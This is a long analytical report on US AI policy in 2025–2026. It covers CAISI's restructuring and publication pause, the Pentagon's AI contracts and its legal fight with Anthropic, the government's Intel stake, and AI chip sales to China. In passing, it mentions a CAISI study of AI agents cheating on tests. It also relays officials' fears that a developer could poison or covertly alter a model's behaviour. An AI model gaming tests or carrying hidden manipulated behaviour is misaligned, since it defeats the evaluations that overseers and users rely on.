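CAISI's technical staff still have a strong reputation. They include Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. But Transformer points out that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published for their models in 2026 list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found problems that the companies didn't mention, but a difference in output would be expected given the two institutes' budgets.

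CAISI's leadership was less stable than its technical work. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer reports that the administration's hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). In November CAISI still had no permanent director, so the head of NIST was also running CAISI.

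On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write CAISI into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it while members worked out what CAISI would need.

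The bill would also require a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. Transformer's sources said some lawmakers had discussed moving it to the Energy Department, the Pentagon or the State Department, partly because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth may conflict with safety. A move to the Pentagon would be strong evidence of securitization under the authority test. As of July 2026, lawmakers had only discussed such a move, and the committee had voted for a civilian body with a legal basis and a bigger budget.

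### New agreements in 2026

In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release and to do related research with the companies. CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect, according to MeriTalk, the Trump administration's priorities.

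Axios calls the new agreements a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach of putting rapid innovation first. That seems right for the White House, but CAISI had kept testing models, and the agreements added three companies to the two that US AISI had started with. Later that month, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed a section about the agreements from its website without saying why.

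NIST also renamed a related group that month. The AI Safety Consortium, which it had set up under Biden to promote guidelines and standards, became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. According to The National (2026), NIST said the new name reflected "newly expanded goals", including the adoption of AI, and would help to carry out the AI Action Plan. The consortium now has six task groups on measuring and evaluating AI. NIST dropped "safety" from the name without replacing it, which again looks more like promoting an industry than securitization.

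### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. The pause was to last while officials carried out Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed a week earlier. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, describes a fight inside the White House over who would review the most powerful models and how much the public would see.

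That order required the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a letter to two of Trump's advisers on 26 June. He accepted that the NSA should have a role and that models could create serious security problems, but argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

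Budd argued for openness by citing competition with China, whereas in threat-based securitization, rivalry is usually a reason for secrecy. He also belonged to the president's party, so he was part of the audience whose acceptance the theory requires. Congress asked further questions in August, according to the Associated Press.

An order to withhold results that a civilian agency would once have published is just what the test of secrecy looks for, so this is better evidence of securitization than anything in Lutnick's statement. It is less clear how much CAISI actually stopped publishing. NIST's list of CAISI's work shows at least three assessments from after the reported order:

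- GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which CAISI assessed in July
- Kimi K3, a Moonshot AI model, which CAISI and UK AISI tested together for cyber abilities
- GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only four months earlier. In the Kimi K3 tests, the two institutes counted how many tasks each model could take to each stage of developing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. NIST reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable model that anyone could download.

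The Associated Press's November statement that CAISI had "stopped publishing its research" is too strong if taken literally. But all three of these models are Chinese, and the AI Action Plan had required CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. The order may have applied only to American models, or officials may have relaxed it.

Either way, much of the decline in public information about American models came before the reported order. Between the o1 test of December 2024 and June 2026, the main evaluations on NIST's list were of Chinese models, with American models included for comparison. The joint reports on Claude and o1 had described those models' weaknesses in detail, but CAISI does not seem to have published anything similar about a new American model since.

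### What CAISI does now

In autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists essentially the same six duties that Lutnick announced in 2025, with "AI" changed to "SI".

The first benchmark from its partnership with Scale AI came out in October. The partnership began in February 2025, when the body was still US AISI, and has continued through two changes of name. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the benchmark, DualChem, as 600 questions about chemistry that could help with either legitimate or harmful work. The government chose the subject. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which got roughly half the questions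 right, and the best got about 67%. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Models usually answered even when they had identified a question as one that might be dangerous.

In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on draft guidance about measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone beyond what they could already do. Comments are due by 22 February 2027. CAISI has also published guidance on preparing for incidents while companies train and evaluate models, and a study of how AI agents cheat on tests. Both are closely related to the problem of models acting autonomously, which Lutnick had left out of his list.

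CAISI's testing seems to have had little effect on the government's biggest decisions. Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in 2026 when the administration restricted two Anthropic models and delayed one of OpenAI's, although its staff appear to have tested at least one of the Anthropic models beforehand. Neither the government nor the companies are legally required to follow CAISI's advice.

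CAISI's independence is also in doubt. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear officials could change or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to Trump might bring CAISI more influence and money. The arrangement is hard to interpret because the Associated Press did not identify the office. Reporting to the national cyber director would bring CAISI closer to the security agencies, but if the office is that of the president's economic advisers, the arrangement would have more to do with industry than with security.

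## What did the Pentagon buy from frontier AI companies, and on whose terms?

In the summer of 2025, around the time US AISI became CAISI, the Pentagon agreed to pay four frontier AI companies up to $200 million each. Together the awards could reach $800 million, more than 50 times CAISI's funding for the 2026 fiscal year. But the Pentagon was buying AI for its own use, as any large organisation might. Its dealings with the companies looked less like ordinary purchasing in early 2026, when it tried to make Anthropic drop its last limits on military use of Claude.

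### What the 2025 awards paid for

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed with OpenAI in June. On 14 July CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI as well, to speed up the military's adoption of AI and "address critical national security challenges".

The companies were to build prototypes. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reports that they would help develop AI workflows, many of them using AI agents, for important national security missions. Bowden (2025), in *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*, describes two-year contracts and a "commercial-first approach", in which the Pentagon would build on technology the companies already had. OpenAI's own examples of the work were fairly mundane (health care for service members, purchasing data and cyber defence),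 but its award also covered "warfighting".

The Pentagon used prototype "other transaction" agreements. Congress lets it sign these without following most federal purchasing rules, partly to attract technology companies that would find those rules too burdensome. If the Pentagon awarded the original agreement competitively and the prototype works, it can move to full production without a new competition. These agreements are weak evidence of exceptional legal powers, because Congress wrote the exemption and the Pentagon uses it for many kinds of technology.

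The $200 million was the most the Pentagon could spend under each agreement. When it signed with OpenAI, it committed just under $2 million, about 1% of that.

Even at their ceilings, the awards were small for the Pentagon and for most of the companies. Spread over two years, they came to $400 million a year, less than 0.05% of a defence budget of roughly $850 billion. In mid-2025 OpenAI was earning about $10 billion a year and Anthropic about $4 billion, so each company's maximum of $100 million a year would have been about 1% of OpenAI's revenue, 2.5% of Anthropic's, and 0.03% of that of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Only xAI, which reportedly expected revenue of about $500 million in 2025, might have come to depend on the money.

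### How the companies opened up to military work

Two years earlier, these awards would have conflicted with some of the companies' own rules. Between January 2024 and February 2025, four leading developers relaxed their policies.

| Company | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January 2024 | Removed its blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses, but still banned using its models to develop weapons |
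| Anthropic | June to November 2024 | Let some government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, then offered it to defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir and Amazon |
| Meta | November 2024 | Opened its Llama models to US national security agencies and their contractors, despite a general ban on military use |
| Google | February 2025 | Dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms |

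Google had made its pledge in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. When it dropped the pledge, its executives argued that democracies should lead the development of AI.

Three of the four companies had changed their policies before Trump returned to office, and OpenAI did so nine months before Biden signed NSM-25, so no presidential order can explain the whole shift. The companies' willingness to work with the military might show that they, as part of the audience, had accepted AI as a security matter. But the Pentagon is a very large customer, and a company could want its business without believing that AI threatens the nation's survival.

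Frazier (2024) had already argued, in *Avoiding a Military-AI Complex*, that NSM-25's call for faster procurement would entrench the few companies able to build frontier models and steer AI towards military ends. He wanted more developers to compete for government contracts, so that officials could choose models partly for how safe they were and how well they protected civil liberties.

### GenAI.mil and the "any lawful use" rule

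On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website where about three million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors could use commercial AI models for ordinary office work such as drafting documents and doing research. It started with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon later announced that it would add models from xAI and OpenAI.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued a more combative AI strategy on 9 January 2026, with a subsection titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. He also ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, which would let the military use a model for any legal purpose, even if the developer's policy prohibited it.

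The clause reversed what the Pentagon had accepted six months earlier, when it gave Anthropic an award while the company's limits were in force. The clause was not unusual in itself, since a customer can insist on its own terms.

### The two uses that Anthropic would not allow

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare",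 broadly the use of AI to kill without human control.

These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing its policy.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions, but not those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then spent three months exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

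Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI enables surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". This is a good objection to the "any lawful use" clause, since a practice may be legal only because nobody foresaw it. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

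The Pentagon mainly argued that a private company should have no veto over military operations. Michael said that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they wanted an exception to one of its limits. If so, it was a bad arrangement, because a commander can't wait for a supplier's answer. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company did not object to that use. Amodei publicly accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

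The two sides were therefore closer than their public statements suggested. They disagreed more about whether a supplier could rule out a use in advance than about who should run a war.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

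The two threats are hard to justify together, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to national security. The second would also have used the Act to force a company to provide a model on the government's terms, which goes well beyond the reporting duty Biden imposed on companies.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He wrote on social media that the company was endangering troops and putting national security "in JEOPARDY". Hegseth then announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic.

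The Pentagon gave its reasons afterwards, in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. In it, Michael wrote that the risk from Anthropic had grown from "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" to "an unacceptable national security threat". He blamed the company's contract demands and its "increasingly hostile" use of the press. This is an unusually clear securitizing move because Michael himself described a commercial disagreement becoming a security threat.

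Two days later, after Hegseth had formally designated the company, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing "we are very close here". Officials don't usually treat a company this way if they believe it might sabotage a war, though Michael may have wanted a deal while also putting pressure on Anthropic.

The government used or threatened several different powers, and the courts did not treat them all alike.

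| Measure | Effect | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Would force Anthropic to supply Claude without limits | Hegseth threatened it but did not use it |
| Trump's directive | Every federal agency stops using Anthropic's products | A California court found that the Pentagon and eight other agencies had acted unlawfully in carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors | No military contractor does any business with Anthropic | The California court found that he had no authority for it |
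| Section 3252, a Pentagon purchasing law | Excludes Anthropic from contracts for national security systems | The California court ruled the designation unlawful |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its supply chain | An appeals court in Washington upheld it, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing |

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in California and one in Washington, because the government had relied on two supply chain laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. Her order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from moving to other suppliers.

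By then, the government had begun to describe its measures in much narrower terms than Hegseth's ban on doing any business with Anthropic. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers told Lin that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system.

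In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against interfering in how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict". Their decision relied heavily on the referent object, the nation at war.

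On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also found that Anthropic did not fall under section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010 to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems.

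Much of her ruling depended on how Claude works. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable the model during an operation, but the company can't alter or shut down the version the Pentagon runs once it has been delivered. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test any new model before it replaces the old one. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. It also accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining objection was that it distrusted the company.

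*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that on 25 September, two of three judges in Washington found the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic sufficient grounds for the label. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design so that it would not do what the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised. Judge Neomi Rao, also in the majority, had called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, disagreed with the majority over the legal definition of a supply chain risk.

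Lin is more convincing on the technical question. If opacity makes a model dangerous, the Pentagon should worry about all its suppliers. The appeals court's point about trust is harder to dismiss, because testing can't rule out every refusal a developer might have trained into a model. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer also feared a "very real prospect of new red lines". However, a buyer that distrusts a supplier can normally buy from another one. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, contrasts the "rarely used" supply chain law the Pentagon chose with the ordinary procurement channels it could have used to wind down the relationship.

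On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of a bad motive. By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

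### Can a supplier set safety terms?

The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's two limits for a time. When it no longer did, Anthropic could refuse to remove them, but only by losing the Pentagon's business. Constantin (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that the Pentagon had moved 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic by September. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials planned to move the rest.

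The Pentagon had other suppliers, so it could leave Anthropic fairly quickly and no longer needed its consent. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. In an internal memo that later became public, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater".

Competition may not improve safety in the way Frazier hoped, because a buyer with more choice may choose the supplier with the fewest restrictions. Limits that apply to every supplier would have to come from Congress or from the government's own rules, such as the NSM-25 framework that Trump rescinded in June 2026. The contract terms in his replacement memorandum give other suppliers a stronger reason to avoid a similar dispute.

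Anthropic told the court that the measures, if they stayed in force, could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", far more than its $200 million award. More than 100 business customers had contacted it with worries about the designation. The Pentagon's influence came more from its ability to frighten Anthropic's other customers than from its own spending.

But the government also depended on Anthropic. In April, less than two months after Trump's directive, Anthropic and the White House discussed working together on Mythos, a new Anthropic model for cybersecurity. The NSA and NASA had reportedly begun using it. This was legal because Lin's injunction was in force by then, but officials were seeking help from a company they had called a threat. A supplier with an unusually good model probably has more power to set terms than the break with the Pentagon suggests.

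### Purchasing and control

The Pentagon controlled how it used the AI it bought, but neither the 2025 awards nor GenAI.mil gave it control over development, meaning the power to decide what a company trains or whether it may release a model to anyone else. The companies kept developing commercial models for their much larger private markets, and some also signed partnerships with the national laboratories.

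The awards and the action against Anthropic also do very differently on the five tests.

| Test | The 2025 awards | The action against Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | National security "challenges" | A company endangers troops and the nation |
| Authority | The Pentagon buys AI for its own use | The president tells every agency which supplier to drop |
| Secrecy | Some contract records stayed unpublished | Anthropic saw the full written determination only after it sued |
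| Exceptional legal powers | None | A rarely used supply chain law, and a threat to use the Defense Production Act |
| Money or ownership | Defence money pays, but it is a small share of most companies' revenue | Anthropic could lose billions from other customers |

The awards meet only the money test, and only weakly. On secrecy, Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reports that The Intercept had to sue for records of the military's work with the four companies, which is a reason to be cautious about how much outsiders knew. But the Pentagon itself had announced the awards and their ceilings, and governments often resist publishing contract details for commercial reasons.

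The action against Anthropic is much better evidence of securitization, especially in its framing and use of exceptional legal powers. Hegseth stretched a law about sabotage to cover a supplier that had openly refused a contract term. But his audience did not fully agree. Anthropic refused, and Lin rejected most of the government's case. Former judges, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting the company in Washington. The appeals court's majority is the most important part of the audience to accept his claim so far.

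Its ruling could also bring the Pentagon closer to influencing how companies develop AI. Katsas saw the risk in Claude's design, specifically in how Anthropic might train the model. Every developer decides during training what its model will refuse to do, and if the full court leaves the ruling in place, a defence secretary could treat those decisions as grounds for excluding a supplier. The Pentagon still could not order a company to train a model differently, but any company that wanted defence work would have to consider how the secretary might view its training decisions.

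## Why did the US government take a stake in Intel, and was it a security measure?

On 22 August 2025, the American chipmaker Intel agreed to issue 433.3 million new shares to the Commerce Department, about 9.9% of the company, in return for $8.9 billion that the government had already awarded it. Trump's officials said the deal would strengthen national security. They had a reasonable case, because the US depends heavily on chips made in Taiwan. But the deal removed most of the conditions that tied Intel's money to building factories, and that same month Trump agreed to let two other American companies sell AI chips to China in return for giving the government a share of the revenue.

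### What the government got for $8.9 billion

Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022 to pay companies to make semiconductors in the US. By the end of 2024 Intel had two awards under the act, one of up to $7.86 billion for its commercial factories and one of $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to produce chips for the defence sector. Intel had received $2.2 billion of the first award when Trump's officials proposed turning the rest into shares.

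The terms are in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors that the company signed on 25 August.

| Source of the money | Amount | Shares | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of the factory award | $5.695 billion | 274.583 million | $20.74 |
| Secure Enclave | $3.175 billion | 158.740 million | $20.00 |
| Total | $8.870 billion | 433.323 million | $20.47 |

The advertised price of $20.47 is therefore an average ($8,869.8 million / 433.323 million shares). Intel's shares closed at $24.80 on the day of the announcement, so the discount was (24.80 − 20.47) / 24.80, or about 17%, which is nearly $1.9 billion over the whole purchase. SiliconANGLE's *Trump says US government will take 10% stake in Intel* (2025) calls the discount slight, while Project Blue's *US government acquires 9.9% stake in Intel* (2025) puts it at about 20%, which is more accurate.

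The 20% figure understates what Intel's other shareholders gave up, because Intel could have earned the same money as grants without issuing shares. Trump wrote on social media that the US had paid nothing for a stake worth about $11 billion. That is roughly true of cash, since the government had already committed the $8.9 billion.

But the government also gave up some of its conditions on the factory award. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 29 August describes how the Commerce Department rewrote the award when the deal closed on 27 August. Intel got its $5.695 billion at once. It no longer had to reach project milestones to be paid, follow the department's workforce policies beyond what the law requires, or share the cash its projects generated above certain thresholds. The department kept the limits on expanding chipmaking in certain foreign countries and on joint research with certain foreign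 entities, and the ban on spending the money on dividends or share buybacks.

The Secure Enclave money still depends on Intel doing the work. Intel put the 158.7 million shares tied to that money into escrow, to be released as the government makes each payment. If any shares are left when the programme ends, the government gets half of them for free and Intel cancels the rest, whatever the reason for the missing payments. The government would therefore have received about 79 million shares even if it had never paid anything.

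### Votes, warrants and the value of the stake

The government has no seat on Intel's board and must vote as the board recommends, including for its nominees. It can vote as it likes only on matters that would break the agreement or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government.

The most restrictive term concerns Intel's foundry, the business that makes chips for Intel and other companies. The government received warrants, which give it the right to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's ownership of the foundry falls below 51%, and they expire in August 2030.

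The warrants give Intel a strong reason not to sell the foundry, because they work as a penalty that grows with its share price. By using them, the government would have gained about $1.2 billion at a share price of $24.80 (240.5 million × $4.80) and about $8.7 billion at $56.28, the closing price on 6 November 2026. Those gains would have come at the expense of Intel's other shareholders.

Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, follows the value of the 433.3 million shares:

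| Date | Share price | Value of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase, August 2025 | $20.47 | $8.9 billion |
| Record close, 22 June 2026 | $140.94 | about $61 billion |
| 6 November 2026 | $56.28 | about $24 billion |

In July 2026 Trump told CNBC that he thought the government had made "60 or $70 billion", but the paper gain was about $52 billion even at the record price. The agreement barred the government from selling at that point, because a year had not passed since closing. Since late August 2026 it has been able to sell through broadly syndicated offerings, in which a group of banks spreads the shares among many investors. In November, Phillips still counted all 433.3 million shares as the government's.

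The government's share of Intel has also shrunk. It was originally 9.9% of Intel's fully diluted stock, according to Bloomberg's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025). Intel then sold new shares to others, including $5 billion worth to Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. By April 2026 Intel had 5,026 million shares outstanding, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), so the government's stake was about 8.6%. In August Intel raised another $20 billion at $95 a share, according to dpa-AFX's *Intel Prices $20 Bln Stock Offering At $95/shr* (2026). That adds about 211 million shares and reduces the government's stake to roughly 8.3%.

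### How Intel came to agree

The deal began in early August 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Intel about its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, who had spent decades investing in Asian technology companies. According to Fortune (2025), Cotton wrote that Tan reportedly controlled dozens of Chinese companies, at least eight of which reportedly had ties to China's military. Trump called on Tan to resign.

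Tan met Trump in the Oval Office on 11 August. Calcalist reports that the only cabinet members with them were Howard Lutnick from Commerce and Scott Bessent from the Treasury, and that Trump asked Tan how he planned to turn the company around. If Trump had mainly been worried about a Chinese security risk at the head of Intel, somebody from defence or intelligence would probably have attended.

Stan (2026), in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, describes what followed, drawing on court documents reported by WIRED. David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, told Intel's chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", because the president expected to announce the deal that Friday. Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but said refusal would have consequences he could not predict. He also suggested that the administration's goodwill could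 help Intel, for instance in its dealings with customers. According to the board's minutes, the proposed terms were "not, in their current form, attractive to the company". The directors approved the deal two days later.

Trump said, according to PC Gamer, that Tan had handed over $10 billion because he wanted to keep his job. Lutnick gave a friendlier version, in which Tan had already told him that he didn't want the grants.

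On any of these accounts, the accusation about China stopped mattering once Intel agreed to hand over shares. Government ownership would not have made Tan's investments safer, so either Trump had decided that they were harmless or he had mostly wanted leverage. Seven months later, Emil Michael similarly called Anthropic a national security threat while still negotiating a contract with it. Intel's consent is also weak evidence that it believed the security argument, because its directors may simply have feared what the government would do to them.

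### Could the Commerce Department turn grants into shares?

The CHIPS Act gives the commerce secretary fairly broad power to make agreements, including "other transactions" of the flexible kind that the Pentagon used for its AI awards. That power is probably the department's best legal argument. The counterargument is that Congress specified grants, loans and loan guarantees and did not mention buying shares. Congress also appropriated the money to get factories built, and a deal that removes the milestones fits that purpose poorly.

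Intel itself was unsure. It warned investors that Congress, the courts or the executive branch could later decide that all or part of the deal was "unauthorized, void or voidable". Among the other risks it disclosed were these:

- The Commerce Department can amend the agreement on its own to comply with future federal laws.
- No other part of the government has promised to support the deal or refrain from challenging it.
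- Intel made 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the US, and foreign governments might apply their subsidy laws to a company partly owned by Washington.
- Other governments might ask for shares in return for their own grants.
- Potential partners or buyers might avoid a company whose large shareholder also writes the laws that govern it.

Intel (2025) described its third-quarter 2025 results as preliminary because it was still consulting Securities and Exchange Commission staff about how to account for the deal.

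Getting a court to decide the legal question is hard, because Intel agreed to the deal and so is unlikely to sue, and federal courts seldom let people sue merely because they pay taxes. The challenge came from a shareholder, Richard Paisner, who alleges that the board "caved to the government's extortion". Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026) lists Lutnick and the Commerce Department as defendants alongside the directors, and classes the case as a review of an agency's decision. Intel's lawyers answer that the board negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. Both sets of defendants asked for dismissal in May 2026, and Stan reports that the judge was due to hear the case on 10 December. The judge could dismiss it without deciding whether the department had the power to take the shares.

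The deal partly meets the test of exceptional legal powers. Trump used no emergency or wartime statute, but his officials stretched a spending law to do something Congress had not voted for, and backed it with a threat.

### Did the stake make the supply of chips more secure?

The security argument for the stake is that the US depends on chips from Taiwan, which produces around 90% of the world's most advanced chips and which China claims. A blockade or an invasion would cut off the chips that American companies and the American military need. Fortune (2025) gives the rationale as technological independence, since Intel was the only major company making advanced chips at scale inside the US. This slightly overstates Intel's position, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had begun producing advanced chips in Arizona. But TSMC does its most advanced work in Taiwan, and a government might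 well want an American company that could replace it.

In Intel's press release on the deal (Intel, 2025), Lutnick spoke of reinforcing "our country's dominance in artificial intelligence while strengthening our national security". This framing was in place before Trump took office. Intel had described its chipmaking as critical to economic and national security when it announced its factory award under Biden in November 2024, and NSM-25 had already directed agencies to make public investments in strategic AI technologies. Trump changed the form of the funding from an award to a government stake.

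It is much less clear that shares serve the purpose better than grants did. The government added no new money. Intel got $5.695 billion sooner, which may have mattered a lot to a company whose planned Ohio factory had been delayed repeatedly. But the government gave up the milestones, which were its main way of making sure the factories were built, and then had to rely on Intel's interest in building them. Shareholders gain when the share price rises, and a company can raise its share price by cancelling an expensive factory.

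Secure Enclave is the most plausible security measure, since it pays for military chips and its conditions stayed in place. But the program predates the deal, and Intel would have owed the Pentagon the same chips even if it had not issued the government any shares.

The warrants are the part of the new agreement most clearly aimed at security, because they discourage Intel from selling its factories. Two weeks before the deal, however, four former Intel directors (Charlene Barshefsky, Reed Hundt, James Plummer and David Yoffie) called for Intel to spin off the foundry as an independent company. According to Fortune (2025), they thought only this could restore Intel's competitiveness and protect American security. Their argument was serious, since a chip designer may hesitate to send its plans to a factory owned by a competitor, but a separate foundry might have run out of money before it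 found enough customers.

The foundry has grown since. Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026) reports that the foundry's third-quarter revenue rose 58% from a year earlier to $6.7 billion. That figure includes payments from other parts of Intel, so it doesn't show how many outside customers the foundry has won.

### Selling AI chips to China

Trump's export decisions are harder to reconcile with a security motive. Since 2022 the US had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, on the grounds that they could help its military. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits, and in April 2025 the administration restricted that too. But in August it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China, and its rival AMD sell the MI308, under licences that would give the government 15% of the revenue.

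The 15% payment to the US Treasury doesn't make these chips less dangerous if they would strengthen China's military, and if they wouldn't, there was no security reason to block them. Supporters of the sales argued on security grounds that Chinese developers who can buy American chips will stay dependent on them and give less business to Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. That might justify granting the licences, but it can't explain the payment, which makes American chips less profitable to sell and does nothing to keep China dependent.

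The fee also raised legal problems. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export control law forbids the government from charging for licence applications. Officials could answer that the companies had agreed to pay, but the companies could not make the sales without the licences.

On 8 December 2025 Trump went further by saying Nvidia could sell the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. That same day, federal prosecutors in Texas announced a case against people accused of smuggling H100 and H200 chips to China, and described such chips as integral to modern military applications.

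In January 2026 the Commerce Department adopted a rule to consider H200 licences case by case, with conditions on quantity and security. Trump arranged to collect the 25% as a tariff when the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, passed through the US on their way to China. He used section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. In substance this is closer to desecuritization, because Trump was moving a product from security control back towards commerce and using a security law to collect the money. It would count as securitization only if judged by the legal powers used.

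### Other stakes

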